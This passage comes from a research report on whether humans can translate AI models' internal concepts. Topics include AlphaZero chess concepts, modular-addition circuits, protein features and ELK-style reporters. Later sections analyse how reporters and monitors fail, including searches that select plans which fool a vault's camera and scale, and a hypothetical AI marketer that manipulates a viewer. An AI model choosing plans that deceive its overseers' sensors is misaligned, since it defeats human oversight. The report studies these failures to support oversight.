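| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |

(Schut and colleagues give the last change as 6 points, which would be right if the second set had also contained 16 puzzles.)

Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, did equally well on three and got worse on two. On average they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. With this many gains, ties and losses, an average of 0.85 requires a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3. The gain is still more than two and a half standard errors above zero, so it probably isn't luck, but it is weak evidence about any one player. If the first grandmaster's five correct solutions had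 been spread at random over the 24 puzzles, there would have been about a 2% chance that all five were in the second set. The fourth grandmaster's change could easily be chance.

What the players learned is less clear. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may just have prompted them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that players at this level already look for such moves. The student networks had a control, training on random positions, and a similar control would have helped with the players. If another group of grandmasters had studied AlphaZero's lines on unrelated puzzles and improved just as much, the gains would not have come from the particular concepts.

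One of the puzzles shows what the players had to learn. White can bring a bishop straight to a good square, and the grandmaster did so. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, so that Black attacks it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seems to waste time, but the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, and White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and stand better. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. In it, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice near White's own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, and called one of the ideas "not natural".

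Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats for long-term aims, but concede that it isn't obvious exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They compared its vector with those for known concepts and found links to controlling space and to recapturing pieces. These links give some idea of the concept but don't define it, so the players could use it to some extent before anyone could explain it.

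Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another chess network, which has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In deeper layers the accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%, and Lomasov and colleagues describe these layers as drifting towards "alien representations". The accuracy may also have fallen for a more ordinary reason, which is that layers close to the output have to settle on a move and may drop information that no longer affects the choice.

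### Addition on a circle

Researchers have explained some unfamiliar methods completely, but only with a lot of work. The best-known case is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network had learned it. The network places each number at a point on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It does this by multiplying coordinates, using the identity

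cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and a similar one for the sine. Mathematicians have known these identities for centuries, but few people would think of using them to add whole numbers.

Later that year, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that other networks learn a different method. They called the first one the Clock and the second the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two points, which gives the midpoint of the line between them. For 3 and 5, the midpoint lies in the direction of 4 o'clock, and doubling that angle gives 8. In general, if k is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the midpoint of a and b is

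cos(k(a − b)/2) × (cos(k(a + b)/2), sin(k(a + b)/2))

The part in the second bracket points halfway between the two numbers. The factor in front is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as the numbers get further apart on the circle. For 8 and 6 on a twelve-hour clock, it is 0.87. For 10 and 4, which are opposite each other, it is zero, so the midpoint has no direction and the networks can't get the answer from that circle. They solve this problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently.

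After doubling the angle, a Pizza network scores each possible answer c by

|cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

which is highest at c = a + b. A Clock network's scores lack the first factor, so researchers can distinguish the two methods by checking whether the scores depend on how far apart the inputs are. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the methods also differ in how they combine the inputs, since the Clock has to multiply them while the Pizza only adds them.

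Which method a network learned depended on its width and on the strength of its attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in the input. Small changes in either could switch a network abruptly from one method to the other. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once, and some used more complicated methods that didn't involve circles. So networks learned different internal methods even on a task where every question had one right answer. A rule for reading the sum from a Clock network's angle would give the wrong number in a Pizza network, where the midpoint sits at half that angle.

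Zhong and colleagues had run every possible input through a later layer of the Pizza network and shown that the layer doubles the angle, but they had not explained how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explained this step as numerical integration, in which a sum of many terms approximates a continuous total. Explaining these tiny networks took more than a year of further work, which gives a little support to the Alignment Research Center's worry that gradient descent may outpace science.

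*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies that a number's remainders can identify it. For example, 8 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

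The networks do something similar with groups of neurons. In one Pizza network that added numbers modulo 59, a group responded strongly to numbers about four apart. This narrows the answer to roughly every fourth number, and groups with different spacings narrow it further until one number stands out. A Clock network showed the same pattern. Two networks can therefore share a concept at one level of description and differ at a more detailed level, so a translator has to choose a level before asking whether their concepts match.

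### Protein features with no matching annotation

Researchers could check the arithmetic networks against every possible input, but they can't do this for networks that learn from proteins, which may encode facts that no biologist has discovered. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns from many of these chains much as an ordinary language model learns from text. Researchers train sparse autoencoders on the model's activations, then compare the resulting features with Swiss-Prot, a database of known protein properties, such as where proteins bind other molecules.

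A feature counts as a match for a concept if its F1 score is above 0.5:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fall on the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences that the feature picks up. A feature can therefore count as a match for some molecule's binding sites, with a score of 0.55, even though it catches only 60% of them and is wrong about half the time when it activates.

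*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied this test to 476 concepts from the database. Features from a 3-billion-parameter model matched 233 of them, while features from an 8-million-parameter model matched only 72 or 95, depending on the type of autoencoder. The larger model therefore had more of the concepts that biologists use. But at most 13% of its features matched any of these concepts, since the best result was 2,677 feature-concept pairs from a dictionary of 20,480 features.

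Even a long list of human concepts seems to leave most of a model's features unlabelled. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how proteins fold and answers questions about their function. The researchers compared its features with more than 9,000 concepts and could label 13.7% of the features. The figure was 1.1% for an untrained dictionary of features, so the matches aren't just chance. Most of the labelled features detect a family of related proteins or a recurring section of a protein. Training on the Gene Ontology, a standard human classification of what proteins do, made the model's features more like biologists' concepts. Of 69 kinds of active site, where an enzyme does its chemical work, 13 had their own feature before that training and 19 afterwards.

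The other 86% may include unknown biology, but there are more ordinary explanations. A feature might respond to part of a known concept, or to something biologists know about but the database doesn't record. It might also be an artefact of the autoencoder, like some of the features that Paulo and Belrose could not find again when they retrained on the same activations.

Automated descriptions can hide this uncertainty. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) used a dictionary of 16,384 features from a protein model with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-5 agents had written a detailed biological description of each feature. That model isn't RumiFold, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. But a system that describes every feature can't identify those that have no human description, just as a verbaliser produces an English phrase for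 any activation.

People can use these features without knowing what they represent. The study used them to predict what enzymes do, and other researchers have steered a model's output by turning features up or down. To find out what an unexplained feature represents, biologists would have to go beyond databases and descriptions, because both draw on what people already know. If a feature activates at an unannotated place in a protein, they could change the amino acids there and measure whether the protein still works. If the change impaired the protein, that would only show that the place matters, and explaining why would take further experiments.

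### Inventing new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes that people coin new words for the concepts that machines use. Describing a new concept in existing words will make it sound like an existing concept, so a truly new one may need its own term. In the AlphaZero study, which Kim also worked on, Schut and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching with puzzles instead of descriptions.

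How much a new word helps depends on what people can already do with the concept. A word for the chess concept could be very useful because the grandmasters could already find some of the moves, and a name would let them discuss whether a new position was an example. But a name would not settle what the concept means. A few puzzles fit many possible rules, so two players might use the same word differently. Researchers could test for this by asking players to pick out new examples and comparing their choices with the vector that produced the puzzles.

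"Clock" and "Pizza" are new words for methods that machines use, and they work well because each has an exact definition. Anyone unsure what "Pizza" means can follow the algebra. A new word for an unexplained protein feature would be easier to use than the feature's number in the dictionary, but it would not help people understand the feature.

### What a language model can put into words

A related question is how much of what a model represents the model can itself express in words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this in several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations h would change the final layer's activations, at the same point in the text or later:

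J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Averaging over a thousand prompts removes effects specific to one context, leaving what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say. Combining J with the model's last step, which converts activations into words, gives one vector for each token in the model's vocabulary. Researchers can then list the words most closely associated with an activation, even if the model never writes them.

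Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top word in several layers was "orange". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much of a concept's representation these word vectors cover. They split the model's vector for a concept into a part they could build from 16 word vectors and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, but it had most of the influence on what the model reported. When the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it, the researchers swapped one item's vector for another's. Swapping only the part built from word vectors put the new item among the model's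 five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same strength. Across all activations, the word vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random vectors would.

Every concept in the swapping experiment had an ordinary name, yet most of its vector lay outside the part built from words. Gurnee and colleagues also examined sparse autoencoder features outside that part, and most of them deal with syntax and bookkeeping, which people can usually describe. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show that 90% of the model is beyond human concepts.

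With the part built from words suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, judged whether a text was positive or negative, and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It did much worse at summarising, translating, and solving problems that required several steps of unwritten reasoning. Anthropic, which develops Claude, says in its own summary that this part isn't involved in most of what the model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts.

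Some information appears among a model's top words only when a question calls for it. When the model had to predict the next word of a passage set in the past, it chose a word in the right tense, but "past" never appeared among the top words. When it was asked about the time of the events, "past" did appear as it read the same passage. The model used the fact in both cases, so someone looking for it in the top words would have missed it unless they had asked about it.

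The method covers only words that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer words and phrases. More importantly for translation, a concept with no word can't have its own word vector. The method can therefore show which human concepts a model is ready to express, but not whether the rest of the model contains concepts that people lack.

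### The concepts that don't get published

Published cases probably make unfamiliar concepts look easier to translate than they are. The grandmasters improved on eight of 13 concepts, but all 13 had already passed a test of whether another network could learn them from examples. At that stage, 97.6% of vectors failed. Schut and colleagues expected many candidates to be known concepts or to apply to only one position, but some of the rejected vectors may have been real concepts that examples couldn't convey. Nobody tried to teach the rejected vectors to a grandmaster, so the success rate doesn't apply to AlphaZero's concepts in general.

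The arithmetic networks were selected differently. Researchers chose a task small enough to check every input, and the two methods with memorable names are the ones they managed to describe neatly. Networks with more complicated methods have received less attention.

Another, simpler reason untranslatable concepts are seldom published is that researchers who find a direction in a network that nobody can teach, explain or use have little to write about. They also can't easily show that it is a concept rather than noise or an artefact of the method that found it. Studies could correct for some of this bias by reporting how many candidates they started with and what happened to each. The protein studies come closest, because the database fixes the list of known concepts in advance and the studies still count the features that match nothing.

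## How translation fails when only some concepts match

A model could share most of its concepts with people and still have a few that nobody manages to learn. This is partial convergence, in which some concepts match across two ontologies and others match roughly or not at all. It probably describes real predictors better than complete agreement or no overlap does. Someone interpreting such a model has to work out which of its concepts match and which only seem to.

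### Five kinds of partial match

The predictor may use a concept that humans lack. Suppose it has learned that a certain pattern of currents in the vault's lock motors means the door will soon open. No engineer has a name for the pattern or knows why it predicts the opening. If the owner asks why the door opened, no correct answer exists in terms the owner knows.

The model may also lack a human concept. If a glass copy looks exactly like the diamond on camera, a predictor that only forecasts video doesn't need to distinguish them. Its internal state then doesn't represent whether the stone in the vault is genuine.

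Sometimes one human concept corresponds to several of the model's. The vault's camera records in colour by day and in infrared at night, and the predictor may have one variable for the diamond in daylight and another for the diamond in infrared. Developers who train a reporter on daytime footage will probably get one that relies on the daytime variable, and so works by day but is unreliable at night. It is hard to tell with sparse autoencoders whether a model splits a concept this way, because different training runs divide the same activations differently.

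Two concepts can also agree in ordinary cases but differ in unusual ones. The predictor's variable for "the vault is closed" might track whether the door is latched, while the owner means that nobody can get in. The two agree until a thief cuts through the wall and leaves the door latched.

Finally, a correct match can become wrong during further training. Suppose a reporter reads whether the diamond is present from one direction in the predictor's activations. The owner then installs a brighter lamp, and the developers retrain the predictor on the new footage. That direction may now track the lamp's reflection on the pedestal, but the reporter will keep answering as before unless somebody checks it.

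When a concept splits, shifts or drifts, a correct translation still exists, and the reporter has found something close to it. The reporter's errors are easy to overlook because it has already answered many questions correctly.

### Two sensors and a rare theft

The approximate version of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem limits how much information a translation can lose, but that may not prevent the problems that rough matches cause. The following calculation, original to this report, applies their bound to a rare event.

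Suppose a theft occurs in 1% of cases and the vault has two sensors, a camera and a scale. Without a theft, both read "safe". During a theft, the thief fools each sensor with probability one half, independently of the other. Let D be whether the diamond is still there. Its entropy is

H(D) = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.081 bits

A sensor that reads "gone" settles the matter, but this happens in only 0.5% of cases. In the other 99.5% it reads "safe", which lowers the probability of theft from 1% to 0.005/0.995, or about 0.5%. On average, the uncertainty that one sensor leaves about the diamond is

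H(D | sensor) = 0.005 × 0 + 0.995 × 0.0456 ≈ 0.045 bits

where 0.0456 is the entropy of an event with a probability of 0.005/0.995. This is the redundancy error. Suppose the predictor's latent mediates perfectly between the sensors, so that the mediation error is zero. The bound on the uncertainty that remains about the diamond, for someone who knows the predictor's latent, is then 2 × 0.045, or about 0.09 bits. This is more than the 0.081 bits of uncertainty there were to begin with, so the bound would hold even if the predictor's latent contained nothing about the diamond.

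The loss can be real, not just a weakness of the proof. A predictor that stores only the camera's reading satisfies mediation, but even the best possible translation from that reading misses half of all thefts. That translation is still right in 99.5% of cases, but thefts are so rare that a reporter that always answers "safe" is right in 99%.

Making thefts rarer lowers the bound but doesn't make it more useful, because the diamond's entropy falls too. If one case in a thousand is a theft, the bound is about 0.012 bits and the entropy is 0.011. Better sensors do help. If a thief fools each sensor in only 1% of thefts, and thefts make up 1% of cases, the bound is about 0.003 bits, less than 4% of the diamond's entropy. But that figure applies to ordinary thieves, not to plans that a search has selected for their good sensor readings.

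### Four plans for translating

People could train a reporter on labelled cases, search for natural latents, map one system's vectors onto another's without paired examples, or learn the model's concepts themselves. Each plan fails under a different kind of partial match, and some of these failures are much easier to notice than others.

| Plan | What it needs | Partial match that breaks it | Would anyone notice? |
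|---|---|---|---|
| Train a reporter | Correct labels for the concepts people will ask about | A split concept, a shifted boundary or drift | Only with correct answers for unusual cases |
| Search for natural latents | Observables that reveal the human concept | A concept missing on the model's side, or a boundary that shifts when sensors fail | Sometimes, because the errors can be calculated |
| Map spaces without pairs | Similar geometry on both sides | A concept missing on either side | Rarely, without some known pairs |
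| Teach people the concept | Good examples, time and a fair test | Drift, or a concept too large to learn | Usually, if the test has known answers |

Good labels for one concept may not help with another. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) examines systems that join a vision model to a language model through a trained adapter. Each model can recognise a zebra on its own, but the combined system fails on zebras if the adapter's training included no pairs of zebra images and text. By contrast, researchers found in 2013 that a linear map between English and Spanish word vectors could translate words outside its training list, because the two languages share some structure.

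An adapter isn't a reporter, but the comparison suggests a limit on the encouraging results from quirky models. Mallen and colleagues showed that a probe can carry one concept, such as whether a sum is correct, from easy cases to hard ones. Their result doesn't show that a reporter trained on questions about diamonds could answer questions about locks. Anyone can also see the zebra failure by looking at the picture, whereas the vault's owner has no such check on a perfect forgery.

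People can detect some failures in a search for natural latents by calculating the mediation and redundancy errors of each candidate it finds. If every candidate has large errors, they know that the observables don't support a concept of this kind. But a candidate with no error can still be the wrong concept. In a version of the two-sensor example where a thief who fools one sensor always fools the other, the two readings always agree, so "the sensors show a theft" is an exact natural latent. Whether a theft occurred is not, because either reading leaves 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it. The search would therefore return the appearance of a theft, with no error, instead of the theft itself.

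Mapping one space onto another without known pairs relies on the overall shapes of the two spaces. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) aligned vision models with language models this way in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*. Their method groups the image vectors and the caption vectors into 30 clusters each, then pairs the clusters so that the distances between image clusters match the distances between their paired caption clusters as closely as possible. It repeats this on different samples and averages the results. It then alternates between pairing individual images with captions and finding the rotation that best fits those pairs.

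They measured the average share of captions that landed closer to an image than its own caption did, which is 0 for a perfect map and 0.5 for a random one. Across 21 pairs of models, the average was 0.154. Among 5,000 captions, the right one would have about 770 others ahead of it on average. CLIP, which learned from 400 million paired examples, scored 0.0006, which puts about three captions ahead of the right one. The unpaired map still sorted photographs into ten classes with 47.4% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. It also worked, though less well, when the images and captions came from different collections. A map like this could tell the vault's owner that a scene contains jewellery, but probably not whether one particular stone has moved.

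The earlier *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) matched classes of images to class names using only the distances within each set. With the best vision model, it matched every class correctly on one set of ten classes and 80% on another. Accuracy fell as the sets grew, and adding certain classes made the matching worse. The method gives every class exactly one partner, so a class without a true counterpart must take one that belongs to another class, which can cause a concept that both sides share to be mistranslated. One standard algorithm found solutions that fit the distances far better than random ones, but only 38% of their pairs were correct, compared with 100% for the best solution.

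Schnaus and colleagues found that the similarity of the two spaces predicted success well. But the usual measures of similarity need matched pairs, so the team could not reliably tell from unpaired data alone whether two spaces were similar enough to align. For the same reason, they reported the average over all runs instead of the best run. Jha and colleagues' vec2vec translator averaged 0.41 on text embeddings, not much better than chance, although selected runs had done very well. Schnaus and colleagues' own method was almost perfect on the same text.

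Translation can work better when a few matching pairs are already known. With up to 20 known pairs, Schnaus and colleagues' method had an error at least 14 times lower than the best competing method. People translating a predictor's concepts could also start with a few pairs they have checked by other means. Those pairs would also let them detect when the map had failed, at least near the concepts the pairs covered.

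Teaching people doesn't require an existing human concept, so it is the only one of these plans that deals directly with concepts humans lack. Its failures are also easier to see, because people can be tested on new cases. However, the grandmasters' puzzles had AlphaZero's moves as an answer key, and the vault has no answer key for thefts that fool everyone, so people might learn a neighbouring concept and never find out. Teaching also takes time, and a predictor that is still training may change before the lessons end.

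Christiano and colleagues mention the more hopeful possibility that developers might need incomprehensible models only for narrow, self-contained subjects such as the behaviour of transistors. People could then learn one new subject at a time and keep their other concepts. They set this possibility aside because they wanted a method that would work even if a model's whole picture of the world was unfamiliar.

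### Asking only what people could understand

Christiano and colleagues also reduced the problem by requiring less of the reporter. In what they call narrow elicitation, it has to answer only questions that already mean something to the person asking, and only when someone who understood what had happened would find the right answer unambiguous. It doesn't have to explain new concepts. If something happens that people have no way to ask about, the reporter may attribute it to chance or say that something happened that its audience can't understand.

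When the owner sees a normal video, the ordinary explanation is that the diamond stayed where it was and a working camera recorded it. But the data might have come from somewhere other than the camera, or the camera might be pointing at a moving picture. The reporter has to rule out these possibilities or report that the ordinary explanation is false, but it doesn't have to describe how the trick worked.

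Christiano and colleagues illustrate the difference with a man whose brain contains tiny machines. If someone asks him for a random number and he says "seven", the reporter may attribute his answer to chance even if the machines influenced it, because people had no better explanation. But if he says "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, people would explain that he learned the answer and remembers it. If a machine instead computed the answer and moved his neurons to say it, a reporter that gave the ordinary explanation would be plainly wrong.

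Christiano and colleagues apply the same idea to a concept that matches badly. Suppose people think flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while an AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the reporter should say miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people use the word for. If someone poisoned the guests one by one, the reporter should say it wasn't miasma, even though the pattern of illness is the same. This gives a sensible rule for concepts with shifted boundaries. But they wouldn't treat a wrong answer about miasma as a clear failure, because the human concept is too vague to settle every case.

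Christiano and colleagues argue that narrow answers may be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to learn, those people can settle the harder questions later. If it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. An ambitious version of elicitation would also tell people whether something they can't understand is influencing their decisions, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that the methods in their report could do this.

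The drawback is that a clever plan looks like chance if it works for reasons people don't understand. Suppose the pattern in the motor currents that no engineer understands makes the vault's lock fail on a night when the guard is ill. If the diamond then disappears, a narrow reporter should still report that it is gone. But it may attribute the lock's failure to chance, as it would if the failure really were an accident, so the owner would not learn that the disappearance was planned.

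In another example, a brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second advertisement, and five years later a viewer decides to spend his life making paperclips. No diamond is missing, and nothing in between looks wrong to him. Christiano and colleagues hope to catch such cases by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if he had seen a different advertisement. Beforehand, he would have been indifferent between this advertisement and many others, and almost none of those would have led him to care about paperclips. The exception stands out even if nobody understands how the advertisement worked.

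The same comparison might help with the lock. If the lock fails under one plan and works under a thousand others that look equally sensible to the owner, the search probably didn't choose that plan by chance. But the comparison requires the predictor to predict what would have happened if other people or AI systems had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues concede that this may remain an open problem even after somebody solves narrow elicitation.

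### Reporters that answer "no translation"

A reporter could also answer "no translation" when a concept has no counterpart. The owner could then reject any plan that gets this answer, as with a reporter that labels unclear cases "ambiguous". But a reporter could avoid all errors by always answering "no translation", which would make it useless. Frequent false alarms would also lead the owner to ignore it. If 10 of 1,000 plans are thefts, and the reporter abstains on those 10 and on 190 harmless ones, 95% of its abstentions are false alarms.

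Training a reporter to abstain at the right times is difficult because people can't label the cases they don't understand. They can label cases that puzzle them, but a human simulator could learn to abstain in those too. It would then confidently answer "safe" when a thief's picture was good enough to puzzle nobody. Abstaining whenever something looks unfamiliar would be too cautious, and choosing which unfamiliar features matter runs into the problem of the mirrored dog.

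Controlled tests would give researchers a better reason to trust an abstention. They could train two predictors that differ only in whether their data included a certain fact, then check that the reporter answers for one and abstains for the other. LatentQA did badly on a similar test by Li and colleagues, who found it reporting facts that only the verbaliser had learned. If a reporter fails such a test, researchers have no reason to believe its other answers.

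A second test checks for concepts that the translation leaves out. Some set of concepts should explain why the camera and scale readings are related. If the predictor's forecast of one reading still depends on the other after people have fixed the value of every concept they know, an untranslated concept is responsible, and people can detect it without a name for it.

In the first version of the two-sensor example, an owner with no concept of theft would find about 0.015 bits of unexplained connection between the sensors, which is small but measurable with enough cases. The test fails if every thief fools both sensors, because both then always read "safe" and there is no connection left to explain. It would therefore catch clumsy thefts that people lack a concept for, but not thefts that always fool both sensors.

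Using several reporters is another possible safeguard. If two reporters each wrongly answer "safe" for one theft in a hundred, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong for one theft in 10,000. Developers could encourage independence by training one on camera footage and the other on sound. But if the same trick fools both, both will still be wrong for one theft in a hundred, and a search over many plans is likely to find such a trick.

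### Where the mismatches fall

Most of these failures would hardly matter if the mismatches affected only trivial details, and there is some evidence that they do. Most of the features that Gurnee and colleagues found outside the word-related part of Claude's activations concerned syntax and bookkeeping, and the unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues studied mattered little. Schnaus and colleagues' maps lost fine distinctions but recovered broad categories, which are often all a person asking about danger needs.

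A model can outperform people without new concepts, by applying familiar ones faster or to more data. For example, a system that watches a thousand cameras at once doesn't need an unfamiliar idea of theft. The opposing view, that mismatches fall where a model is most capable because it has learned something people haven't, therefore overstates how often superior performance needs new concepts. The chess evidence does fit that view, since Schut and colleagues found candidate concepts by looking at positions where a stronger version of AlphaZero disagreed with a weaker one.

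The harmless-detail view is probably right about most of what a model represents, but I think this is much less reassuring for the vault than it sounds. Suppose only one plan in a thousand exploits a mismatch between the predictor's concepts and the owner's. A search through a million plans would find about a thousand of them. A plan that controls the picture can look perfect, while one that doesn't may show the diamond in shadow or a guard arriving late. The search picks the plan that looks best, so even a rare mismatch could decide which plan it picks.

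The owner can reduce this risk by searching less hard and accepting a plan that is merely good enough. If 100,000 of the honest plans in that million look good enough, and so do all thousand deceptive ones, choosing at random among these 101,000 gives about a 1% chance of picking a deceptive plan.
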